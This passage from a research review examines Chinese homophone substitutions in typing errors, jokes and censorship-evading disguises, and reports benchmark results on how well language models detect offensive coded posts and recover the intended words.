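or about one in twenty. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the annotators discarded sentences that had several plausible corrections. The posts are also more than ten years old, so the rate may have changed.

In over 97% of these errors, the wrong character counted as similar in sound to the right one because their pinyin was identical or differed by a single letter. Hu and colleagues appear to ignore tone, so characters with identical pinyin may still differ in tone. The one-letter rule is loose, since it counts ma and la as similar. *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT* (2020) estimates that about 80% of Chinese spelling errors are homophones, which is compatible with the Weibo figure if most of the remaining errors are near-homophones.

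In the Weibo posts, 49.4% of the errors formed another real word of two or more characters, such as 不在 ("not at") for 不再 ("no longer"), compared with an average of 23.3% in three older collections of errors by people learning Chinese. Input software causes the difference by suggesting words that fit the preceding text. A learner wrote 错勿 for 错误 (cuòwù, "mistake"), but a native speaker typing pinyin would hardly ever see 错勿 among the suggestions. A substitute generated by a rule, such as 服雾 for 服务 ("service"), therefore looks more like a learner's mistake than a native typist's.

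### What typing errors did to older models

*READIN* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected typing errors by having people retype the texts of four existing tests. Three people typed each text, each with different pinyin software. They had to keep up about 40 characters a minute and could not correct anything.

In a sample of 240 typed texts, 56% of the errors came from choosing the wrong word from the software's list and 44% from typing the wrong pinyin. One typist picked 历程 (lìchéng, "course of events") instead of 里程 (lǐchéng, "mileage") in a question about cars. Another typed only the initials "yjl" for 要尽力 (yào jìnlì, "must do our best") and got 药剂量 (yàojìliàng, "drug dosage"). The second error isn't a homophone, so a rule based on pronunciation would never produce it. When two judges compared these errors with random homophone substitutions, they found the typed errors more plausible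 87.5% of the time.

The target models were relatives of BERT and the translation model mBART50, all trained on correctly typed text. These are older models, so their scores don't show how current ones would perform. The table shows the score on the original text, the average over the three typed versions, and the average of the worst results for each text.

| Task | Measure | Original | Average | Worst of three |
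|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that two questions mean the same | Accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 42.8 | 15.2 |
| Recognising that two questions differ | Accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 81.9 | 65.9 |
| Answering questions about a passage | Exact answers (%) | 69.8 | 60.8 | 46.7 |
| Turning a question into a database query | Exact matches (%) | 44.9 | 28.9 | 12.0 |
| Translating news into English | BLEU | 23.2 | 16.4 | 9.4 |

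BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two rows come from one task and one model, a version of RoBERTa. Si and colleagues explain that the model treats shared words as evidence that two questions mean the same thing. Typing errors reduce the number of shared words, so the model answers "different" more often, sometimes correctly. The average of the two accuracies fell from 72.3% to 62.3%, a much smaller loss than the one in the first row.

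These tests contained more errors than ordinary typing does. The typists worked fast and could not go back, so they got 17% to 19% of characters wrong on average, whereas a typical Weibo sentence has no errors. They also used keyboards, while many people type on phones. *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025), a survey of the field, describes AlipaySEQ, a collection of misspelled searches from phones. Its texts are short, and certain errors recur often.

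### Jokes and disguises

Deliberate substitutions seem to be much rarer than typing errors, at least in restaurant reviews. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) found coded wording in 19 (0.35%) of 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants on Google Maps. In the title's example, 不好吃 (bù hǎo chī, "not tasty") sounds like 报吃 (bào chī, "newspaper eat") when spoken quickly. The reviewer wrote "newspaper eat" in English, so a restaurant owner who doesn't know Chinese would see only nonsense.

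Many of the expressions they counted are playful spellings rather than disguises, such as 炒鸡 (chǎo jī, "fried chicken") for 超级 (chāojí, "super") and 灰常 (huīcháng, "grey often") for 非常 (fēicháng, "very"). The share of reviews with a real disguise must therefore be below 0.35%. The rate could be much higher on Chinese platforms, where writers have filters to avoid.

Wan and colleagues then searched a much larger set of reviews for known expressions and collected 900 coded reviews. Homophones written in characters made up 65% of the substitution types they recorded, and pinyin, letters and other phonetic symbols made up another 21%. The 900 reviews contained only 184 different expressions, and the search method favours familiar ones, which a model may have memorised.

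Chinese authorities and platforms have tried to discourage such wording. In July 2022, Weibo announced a crackdown on homophones and misspelled words that spread harmful information, according to Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*. On 11 October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign against irregular language online, with the stated aim of creating a healthier environment for minors. The announcement, reprinted in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, lists distortions of the sound, form and meaning of words, invented jargon and memes, and the overuse of obscure expressions, especially on trending lists and home pages.

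The announcement does not name homophones, but its phrase "distorting the sound" plausibly covers them. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language* reported that they were a target, and China Digital Times read the announcement the same way. A separate notice from the education ministry explicitly asked schools to avoid improper homophone characters in formal writing and in public, according to a newspaper column by 木须虫. None of these announcements includes figures on how common the practice is.

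A filter that enforces a rule against distorted spelling has to detect substitutions even in friendly jokes, whereas a filter for insults has to identify what the writer meant. Wan and colleagues tested detection by asking models whether a review contained coded wording, with a definition and examples in the prompt. Recall is the share of coded reviews that a model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged reviews that were coded.

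| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The precision figures would be much lower in everyday use, because about 12% of the reviews in the collection were coded, compared with 0.35% of the restaurant reviews. At the same error rates, DeepSeek-V3.2 would catch 28 of the 35 coded reviews among 10,000 restaurant reviews and wrongly flag about 300 others. There would probably be fewer false alarms than that, because some of the uncoded reviews in the collection were near misses from the search.

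DeepSeek-V3.2 also had to classify each substitution by type. It correctly identified 57% of the homophones that form no word, such as 灰常, but only 46% of those that form a real expression, such as 炒鸡. It may have detected some of the substitutions it missed but misclassified their type.

### Altered posts on Weibo in 2015

*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015), an early study of deliberate disguise, measured how Weibo treated altered posts and how well readers understood them. The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and reposted each one twice, once unchanged and once with homophones in place of its sensitive keywords. A program chose the homophones, so these are not natural substitutions, and the results describe the Weibo of a decade ago.

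| | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Average time before individual removal | 1.3 hours | 3.9 hours |

Among posts that Weibo removed individually, altered posts lasted three times as long as originals, but about the same share of all altered and original posts survived to the end. The threefold difference is based on only 31 original posts. Most of the other originals that disappeared did so because Weibo shut down the accounts that posted them. The accounts were new and had no followers, and many of the posts were about old news, so Weibo may have treated them more leniently than usual.

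Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues hired 22 native speakers online to test whether people could read the altered posts. Three people read each post, knowing that some words had been replaced by homophones, and tried to find these words and guess the originals. Readers reported difficulty in only 3% of the 1,824 readings, and for 605 of the 608 posts, most readers reported none. Yet they guessed all the original keywords in only 30% of the readings, and at least half of the keywords in 60%.

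Readers can therefore feel that they understand a post without recovering the words that an attacker changed, which could not be seen from the ratings and labels in the attack studies. The substitutes in the Weibo study matched the original words in sound only when tone was ignored, and the program had shortened some of the longer keywords, so readers might recover more words from perfect homophones of the full keywords.

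### Five hundred posts from RedNote

A program disguised the offensive posts in ToxiCloakCN. *Lost in Pronunciation* describes PCR-ToxiCN, a collection of comments whose writers made the substitutions themselves. The researchers gathered comments from RedNote, the Chinese social media app also known as Xiaohongshu, and dropped those that were unclear without their context. Three native speakers labelled each remaining comment as offensive or inoffensive and noted the type of substitution. Their agreement on offensiveness was high (Fleiss' kappa 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they settled disagreements by discussion. The final collection has 250 offensive and 250 inoffensive comments.

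| Type | Offensive | Inoffensive | Harmless example | Intended wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 169 | 183 | 李姐 (Lǐ jiě, "Sister Li") | 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand") |
| Letters | 50 | 37 | eye | 爱 (ài, "love") |
| Digits | 13 | 19 | 88 (bā bā) | 拜拜 (báibái, "bye-bye") |
| Mixed | 18 | 11 | 1个鸡会 ("1 chicken meeting") | 一个机会 (yí gè jīhuì, "a chance") |

A rule that looks up Mandarin homophones would find 李姐 but miss the English word "eye". The inoffensive posts are also useful because they contain jokes and typing errors of the same four types, so a model that treats every odd spelling as a disguised insult would raise many false alarms.

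According to *Lost in Pronunciation*, near-homophones are users' most common way of evading filters, but the paper gives little evidence for this. It cites the 2015 Weibo study, in which a program chose the substitutes, and does not report how many perfect and near-homophones appear in its own 500 posts.

### How the models did

The researchers tested five ordinary models and two designed to reason before they answer, o3-mini and QwQ-32B. The F1 scores below are for the "offensive" label alone, so they are not comparable with ToxiCloakCN's macro-F1. The last two columns show the results of prompting an ordinary model to analyse the post step by step before answering.

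| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall, step by step | F1, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.877 | 0.544 | 0.672 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 0.808 | 0.572 | 0.670 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.795 | 0.588 | 0.662 | 0.472 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.780 | 0.524 | 0.627 | 0.404 | 0.545 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.881 | 0.472 | 0.615 | 0.416 | 0.562 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.436 | 0.597 | 0.372 | 0.533 |
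| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.833 | 0.420 | 0.559 | 0.368 | 0.510 |

Even the best F1, 0.672, is barely above the 0.667 that a program would get by flagging every post. Unlike that program, every model made far more errors by missing offensive posts than by flagging inoffensive ones. GPT-4o, for example, missed 141 offensive posts but wrongly flagged only 6 of the 250 inoffensive ones.

Step-by-step prompting lowered the F1 of all five ordinary models, by 0.046 to 0.082. Each model detected fewer offensive posts, while false alarms stayed level or fell. One post appears to say that a building is sheltered from the wind, but the characters sound like an insult. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both worked through the definition of offensiveness, found nothing in the literal sentence that matched it, and classified the post as harmless. GPT-4o also reported finding no offensive homophones.

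The step-by-step prompt mentioned homophones but didn't ask the models to convert the text to pinyin, which had helped in Yue and colleagues' tests. The models' reasoning addressed the wrong question. Prompts that supplied the pinyin did raise the scores of the two models tested. The step-by-step prompt also described the model's role slightly differently, and that difference in wording may explain a small part of the drop.

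The reasoning models did not have a clear advantage either. Their F1 scores were only 0.01 higher than Qwen2.5-72B's, and they received a different prompt.

The type of substitution made a larger difference than the choice of model. The researchers report separate F1 scores for the Qwen models and QwQ-32B, and the scores given here are for the standard prompts.

| Model | Characters | Letters | Digits | Mixed |
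|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.439 | 0.833 | 0.526 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.528 | 0.832 | 0.769 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.574 | 0.891 | 0.741 | 0.875 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.593 | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.710 |

Character substitutions were the hardest type for all four models. The researchers had expected mixed substitutions to be especially difficult, but the models handled them better, although 29 posts are too few for a precise comparison. The researchers suggest that changed characters disrupt the meaning of a sentence. Letters and digits also disrupt it, but they make it obvious that something is unusual. A character substitution can leave a sentence that makes literal sense, like the one about the building, so nothing prompts the model to look for a second meaning.

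The high scores for letters seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' test, in which reducing words to their first letters did almost as much damage as replacing them with homophones. This is probably because their program abbreviated any word it was given, while people mostly use well-known abbreviations, which a model may have memorised.

### What the missing originals hide

The 500 posts have no unaltered counterparts, so their scores cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from sound. Models also miss insults in plain text, particularly indirect ones. For offensive posts, the effect of the substitution is

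(share missed with the substitution) − (share missed in plain wording),

and PCR-ToxiCN provides only the first number. o3-mini missed 45.6% of the offensive posts. If it would have missed 10% of them in plain wording, the substitutions account for about 36 points. If it would have missed 40%, because the posts are sarcastic or use unfamiliar slang, they account for fewer than six. (The 10% and 40% are invented.) The matched pairs in the look-alike test by Wang and colleagues avoid this problem.

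The selection of comments may also have affected the scores, in both directions. The researchers could collect only comments still on the site, so they would have missed any that RedNote's filters had already removed, which may have made the collection harder than the full stream of comments. Dropping comments that needed context made it easier, and so did requiring annotators to understand the disguise, since an insult that nobody could work out would not have been labeled "offensive". The researchers also reworded longer comments to avoid copyright problems, so some of the text is not exactly what users wrote.

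READIN shows that a dataset can have both natural errors and matched originals, because its typists started from existing texts. For PCR-ToxiCN, native speakers could start from the posts and rewrite each one without the substitutions.

No published study appears to have done this, or to have rerun PCR-ToxiCN on models released in 2026. The seven models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and all have since been superseded. Newer models may have learned more slang in training, but the 500 posts are public and may also be in their training data. A higher score today would therefore be hard to interpret without a fresh set of posts.

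## Whether language models can recover the intended word

A model can label an altered text correctly without identifying the intended word, as GPT-4o did when it misread 家爆 but still called the post offensive. It can also identify the word and then choose the wrong label. Classification scores therefore don't measure whether a model recovered the word, and some researchers instead give it the substitute and ask for the intended word.

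Suppose that two models each label 70% of altered hotel reviews correctly (all figures in this example are invented). The first recovers the changed word in 40% of the reviews, labels all of those correctly, and gets half of the others right from the remaining text or by luck:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The second model recovers every word but mislabels 30% of the reviews, perhaps because it mistakes polite complaints for praise. Help with pronunciation could improve the first model but not the second.

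A model is much less likely to succeed by guessing in a recovery test than in a test with two labels, because there are thousands of possible words. Recovery also requires more than judging whether two given characters sound the same, which is one of the tasks in Ji and colleagues' PinyinBench. But the prompt reveals that a word is disguised, so a good score doesn't show that the model would notice the disguise in an ordinary review.

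### Idioms in nonsense characters

Phun-Bench, a set of tests by Yue and colleagues, uses chengyu, traditional idioms that usually have four characters. A program searched for a perfect homophone for each character in 2,857 idioms common in news text, which produced 1,098 altered idioms. For example, 人杰地灵 (rén jié dì líng, praise for a place and its people) became 仁截帝聆, which is meaningless. After three solved examples, the model had to name the original idiom behind a new string, and only an exact match counted as correct.

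Such strings hardly ever occur in training data, so a model can't have memorised them, and it has no surrounding sentence from which to infer the answer. But four syllables nearly always identify a single idiom, which makes the task easier in that respect than recovering 差 ("poor") from 服务很岔.

Most of the models could give the correct pronunciations. When Yue and colleagues asked for the pinyin of single characters, GPT-4o got all the everyday characters and 99% of the less common ones right, compared with 98% and 72% for human participants.

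People still did better at recovering the idioms. Yue and colleagues report that three native speakers, all undergraduates, split 100 altered idioms and 100 puns and got nearly 100% right. With three people and about 33 idioms each, this is only a rough indication of human ability. Readers in the 2015 Weibo study did far worse, but the students had an easier task because they knew they were looking for a common idiom with exactly the same sound.

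The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Yue and colleagues measured the two steps through pinyin separately, and the third column multiplies them.

| Model | Characters to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Both steps, calculated | Characters to idiom directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.9 | 41.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 89.8 | 71.2 | 63.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 15.2 |
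| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 97.2 | 89.7 | 87.2 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 93.0 | 96.2 | 89.5 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 |

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and all have successors. The reasoning models answered 300 items per task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered 500, and the others answered the full set.

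### What the two steps imply

GPT-4o converted 99.6% of the strings to pinyin correctly and found 94.6% of the idioms from their pinyin. Someone who used it for one step and then the other could therefore expect to recover

0.996 × 0.946 = 0.942,

or about 94% of the idioms. When it had to answer directly, it recovered 61.8%.

Multiplying the two accuracies assumes that failures at one step are unrelated to failures at the other. The 32-point gap is much too large to come from this assumption. GPT-4o would get both steps right for 94.2% of idioms if it failed on different idioms in each step, and for 94.6% if the failures overlapped completely.

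This gap is the main evidence for Yue and colleagues' view that models use pinyin to connect words that sound alike. GPT-4o has the knowledge for both steps but often fails to combine them when it answers immediately. It apparently has neither a strong direct link from 仁截帝聆 to 人杰地灵 nor a reliable way to use the pinyin without writing it down.

A second experiment limits this conclusion. Yue and colleagues gave the models single characters and asked for five others with the same pronunciation. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, close to the 95.6% expected from going through pinyin in two steps. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 66.8% and 66.9%, so going through pinyin offered no advantage. They suggest that the models had memorised groups of homophones from dictionaries.

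Models can directly link common characters that sound alike, even if they have no such links for newly made strings. Given 服务很岔, a model may well be able to list 差 among the homophones of 岔, but it would still have to detect that 岔 is a substitute and pick the right character from the list.

### Puns in a sentence

A second Phun-Bench task supplies context with 1,684 sentences, each containing a pun that is a perfect homophone of an ordinary expression. One sentence describes a photograph taken by day as a 避夜照 (bìyèzhào, "night-avoiding photo"), which sounds the same as 毕业照 ("graduation photo"). The model had to pick out the pun and write the ordinary expression.

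| Model | Found the pun | Recovered the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.0% | 78.2% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 98.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 99.0% | 81.3% |

All five models nearly always found the odd word but recovered the intended expression much less often. The high detection rates don't show that the models would notice a disguised word in ordinary text, because every test sentence contained a pun and the prompt included this information.

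GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did better on puns than on idioms, while the two reasoning models did worse. The sentence containing each pun probably helped GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The puns also came from an existing collection, so the models may have seen some in training. But the answer to a pun could be any common expression, not just an idiom, which left more candidates to search. Multiplying DeepSeek-R1's separate scores for finding the pun, spelling it in pinyin and converting the pinyin gives 93%, 12 points above its actual score.

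### Reasoning before the answer

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, recovered 97.7% of the idioms, against 66.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. The two models also differ in training, so Qwen3 provides a cleaner comparison. Its users can switch reasoning on or off in the same model. Yue and colleagues tested eight sizes:

| Qwen3 model | Idioms, reasoning off | Idioms, reasoning on | Puns, reasoning off | Puns, reasoning on |
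|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| 4B | 8% | 41% | 23% | 22% |
| 8B | 14% | 67% | 35% | 36% |
| 32B | 24% | 76% | 45% | 53% |
| 235B | 37% | 98% | 54% | 70% |

The sizes are in billions of parameters. Reasoning made little difference to the smallest model, perhaps because it had learned too few pronunciations or idioms to reason with. Reasoning removed almost the whole gap on idioms for the largest model, but only about a third of its errors on puns. The results also vary between test set-ups. With reasoning on, the 8B model scored 67% here but 56% in the main experiment.

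Given 呻鳞骑竟, DeepSeek-R1 wrote out each character's pronunciation in its reasoning, combined the syllables into "shēn lín qí jìng", and identified 身临其境, an idiom for feeling as if one were there. Qwen3-8B tried the same method on 案怖臼颁 (àn bù jiù bān) but left out the tones. It answered 安步就班, which is not an idiom, and made up a definition for it. The correct answer was 按部就班 ("in the proper order").

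Reasoning helps on Phun-Bench, while step-by-step prompts failed on PCR-ToxiCN. These results are compatible because the PCR-ToxiCN prompts asked only for a label, whereas the Phun-Bench prompts told the model that there was a hidden idiom and that only the sound mattered. A moderation service might therefore get better results by asking for the intended wording before the label, though none of these experiments tests this order.

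### Memorised internet spellings

The idioms in Phun-Bench are new strings, whereas many substitutions online are established jokes. To compare the two, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, collected 365 substitutions from Weibo and Tieba, such as 蕉绿 (jiāolǜ, "banana green") for 焦虑 ("anxiety") and 鸭梨 (yālí, a kind of pear) for 压力 (yālì, "pressure"). Their data set, HomoP-CN, also has four altered versions of each spelling that people are unlikely to have used. The table shows how often four models restored the original word, with 鸭梨 as the example.

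| Version | What has changed from the internet spelling | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 鸭梨 (yālí) | Nothing | 83.3% | 62.2% | 21.6% | 5.2% |
| 鸭黎 (yālí) | One character, same sound | 63.6% | 42.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| 鸦黎 (yālí) | All characters, same sound | 51.5% | 33.7% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 鸭莉 (yālì) | One character, different tone | 53.7% | 38.6% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
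| 讶利 (yàlì) | All characters, different tones | 37.0% | 34.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each scored 20 points lower when a single character was replaced with a perfect homophone, so they weren't relying only on sound. Memory alone didn't explain their performance either, because they still recovered the intended word from many altered spellings that they are unlikely to have seen before.

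Ma and colleagues combine these results into a consistency ratio. For each internet spelling that a model restores, they calculate the fraction of its four altered versions that the model also restores, then average these fractions. If a model restores 鸭梨 and two of its altered versions, that word contributes 0.5. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the model works out the word each time, while a ratio of 0 would suggest that it has memorised the familiar spellings.

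Ma and colleagues give the ratios only in charts, but the scores above set limits on them. DeepSeek-R1 restored 51.4% of the altered versions on average. Even if all of these belonged to words whose internet spelling it had also restored, its ratio could be at most

0.514 / 0.833 = 0.62.

The ratio must be at least 0.42, because the spellings that the model failed to restore can account for only some of the correct versions. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.60 for o3-mini and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama3.1-8B restored only 19 of the 365 spellings, too few for its ratio to mean much.

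A low ratio isn't proof of memorisation, since the altered versions may be harder. Most of the examples have two characters, and without a sentence for context more than one word may fit, especially after a tone change. Human scores would show how much harder the altered versions are, but Ma and colleagues don't give any. They also altered the internet spelling rather than the intended word. For example, changing 鸭梨 to 鸭莉 changes the tone but produces an exact homophone of the intended word, 压力, so the altered version should be easier for a model that works from sound.

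All four models did worse on internet spellings that are existing words, like 鸭梨, than on meaningless ones, like 蕉绿. The literal meaning apparently interferes, as it did for the character substitutions in PCR-ToxiCN. The models had the most trouble with spellings that run syllables together, such as 酱紫 (jiàngzǐ, "dark purple") for 这样子 (zhèyàngzi, "like this"). The two small models restored none of these.

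### Context, pinyin and examples

Ma and colleagues then put each internet spelling into a sentence. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 89.6%, and o3-mini's from 62.2% to 72.3%. With the sentence, DeepSeek-R1 restored 40 words that it had missed without it, but missed 17 that it had restored without it. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the sentences around the original words and native speakers checked them, so they may be clearer than real posts. A small check with sentences from Weibo suggests that this difference matters mainly for weak models. Qwen2.5-7B restored 80% of the words in DeepSeek-V3's sentences but 64% in those from Weibo, while DeepSeek-R1 restored nearly all in both.

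Three additions to this prompt had quite different effects:

| Prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 89.6% | 72.3% | 29.3% | 5.8% |
| With pinyin | 89.6% | 72.3% | 26.9% | 3.6% |
| With a request to reason step by step | 87.1% | 71.8% | 27.7% | 9.9% |
| With examples of human reasoning | 91.0% | 76.2% | 40.0% | 16.4% |

Adding pinyin didn't help any of the models, which seems to conflict with the Phun-Bench results. One likely reason is that Phun-Bench uses only perfect homophones, so the altered string and the answer have the same pinyin. Many internet spellings are only near-homophones. The pinyin of 酱紫, "jiàngzǐ", is hardly closer to the intended "zhèyàngzi" than the characters themselves are. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also reason by default, so they may already have worked out the pinyin without being given it.

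A general request to reason step by step slightly lowered three of the four scores. One model had correctly restored 非珠牛 (fēi zhū niú) as 非主流 (fēizhǔliú, "non-mainstream"), but when it reasoned, it split the expression in the wrong place and answered "African drum". The examples of human reasoning, which compared the pinyin of the whole expression with that of the original, raised all four scores. Asking a model to recover the word is therefore not always enough, because its reasoning also has to use the sound effectively.

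Some wrong answers were close to the intended word. For 石乐志 (shí lè zhì), which stands for 失了智 ("lost one's mind"), a model reasoning step by step answered 失智 ("lose one's mind"). This answer counts as wrong, although the error would hardly affect a classifier.

### Riddles that nobody had seen

*Reasoning or Memorization* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds the human comparison that HomoP-CN lacks. It tested models on xiehouyu, traditional two-part riddles whose answer is often a pun. People say "Confucius moves house" of someone who keeps losing, because the answer, 净是书 (jìng shì shū, "nothing but books"), sounds the same as 净是输 ("nothing but losses").

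Hu and colleagues took 300 homophonic riddles from a dictionary and added 243 new ones that linguistics students had written and that had passed a check. In one, a nephew picks up a shield to 守舅 (shǒu jiù, "guard his uncle"), which sounds like 守旧 ("cling to old ways"). Models and more than 100 native speakers had to choose the intended answer from four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. At least five people answered each riddle.

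| | Unfamiliar riddles from the dictionary | New riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 72.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 92.4% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83.7% | 45.0% |

People found the new riddles only slightly harder than old ones they didn't know. But six leading models from Chinese companies scored an average of 23.6 points lower on the new riddles, which suggests that they had memorised many obscure dictionary riddles. Six models from American companies scored 5.1 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score didn't drop, and it beat the human average on the new riddles by 24 points, so a model can score well without having seen the answers.

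The riddle test is weaker evidence about recovering words than about reasoning in general. The three wrong options came at random from other riddles, so a model could sometimes pick the right one by its meaning alone. Most of the new riddles also reuse a pair of homophones from an old one, so a model could have learned the pair without working it out from the sound. For example, 舅 ("uncle") and 旧 ("old") appear together in a well-known riddle about a nephew with a lantern.

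Hu and colleagues also asked three models from 2025 to explain the riddles. Native speakers judged that DeepSeek-R1 named the right homophone in 85% of its explanations of new riddles, and Qwen-max and Kimi-K2 in 67.5%. The models most often failed on near-homophones. For example, one riddle describes a wandering monk as 没寺找寺 ("has no temple and looks for one"), which stands for 没事找事 ("asks for trouble"). 寺 is sì and 事 is shì, which many southern speakers pronounce alike. When models couldn't find a homophone, they sometimes invented one and attributed it to a dialect. Hu and colleagues also cite PhonoThink, a 2025 method that trains models to resolve ambiguous sounds.

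### New slang in 2026

*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 new Chinese expressions, 377 of them homophones written in characters. An example is 雨女无瓜 (yǔ nǚ wú guā, "rain woman without melon") for 与你无关 (yǔ nǐ wú guān, "none of your business"). The models first had to define each expression on its own. They then saw it in a sentence and had to write the original phrase exactly.

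| Model | Correct definition of homophones | Original phrase restored |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 61.3% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 33.7% |

Every expression had to appear in at least five posts on RedNote, so the models may have seen many of them in training. Even so, none restored more than 69% of the homophones. Zhao and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning made a large difference in Phun-Bench, so these scores probably understate what the models can do.

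Zhao and colleagues stress that models often understand an expression but give a paraphrase instead of the original phrase. The averages for homophones don't show this clearly, since four of the five models above scored higher on restoring the phrase than on defining it. The sentence included in the restoration task may have helped, as the definition task had none. The pattern is clearer for characters split into their parts, where Kimi-K2.5 defined 83% but restored only 59%. A paraphrase such as "it doesn't concern you" would usually be good enough for a content filter, so an exact-match score can understate a model's usefulness.

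## What language models encode about pronunciation

A model that fails to recover 差 (chà, "poor") from 服务很岔 may lack information about how the characters sound, or it may have that information and fail to use it. Its answers alone don't show which. Ji and colleagues therefore asked models to compare the sounds of characters, searched the models' internal states for information about sound, and changed those states to see whether the output changed accordingly. The models encoded a good deal of information about pronunciation but used it unevenly, and they used information about tone the least.

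### Comparing two characters

PinyinBench, the test that Ji and colleagues built, has 38,183 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. The true statement might be that 摆 (bǎi, "put") and 百 (bǎi, "hundred") have the same initial, final and tone. The false one might replace 百 with 白 (bái, "white"), which differs from 摆 only in tone. A model that guesses is right half the time.

Ji and colleagues tested 17 models. Fifteen were Qwen base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The other two were Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which was also trained on audio, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model run with reasoning switched off. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and are now outdated, but most of the work on internal states uses them. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

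| What differs from 摆 (bǎi) | Example | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Omni-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, final and tone | 弟 (dì) | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 88.2 | 98.4 |
| Initial and final | 底 (dǐ) | 56.9 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| Initial and tone | 代 (dài) | 53.9 | 68.6 | 69.8 | 81.3 | 95.4 |
| Final and tone | 必 (bì) | 53.9 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 81.8 | 95.1 |
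| Initial | 歹 (dǎi) | 53.6 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 81.7 | 92.3 |
| Final | 比 (bǐ) | 53.9 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Tone | 白 (bái) | 51.6 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 72.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 72.7% when only the tone differed and above 90% otherwise. A model would be expected to score 72.7% if it reliably answered about 45% of the tone-only questions and guessed on the rest. The six Qwen2.5 base models scored between 51.1% and 55.7% on the tone-only questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

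A difference in tone also added little when the syllables already differed in another way. Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.7% when only the initial differed and 68.6% when the tone differed as well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained three to four points from the extra tone difference.

Ji and colleagues say people can tell such characters apart extremely easily, but they tested no people. Some native speakers wrongly claimed that characters like the one for ròu have homophones, which suggests that people's explicit judgments about tone can also be wrong. But those speakers had to search their memory for a match, which is harder than comparing two characters on a page.

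A second set of statements named the feature to compare, such as "摆 and 百 have the same tone". Tone was again generally the hardest feature, and rarer characters were harder than common ones.

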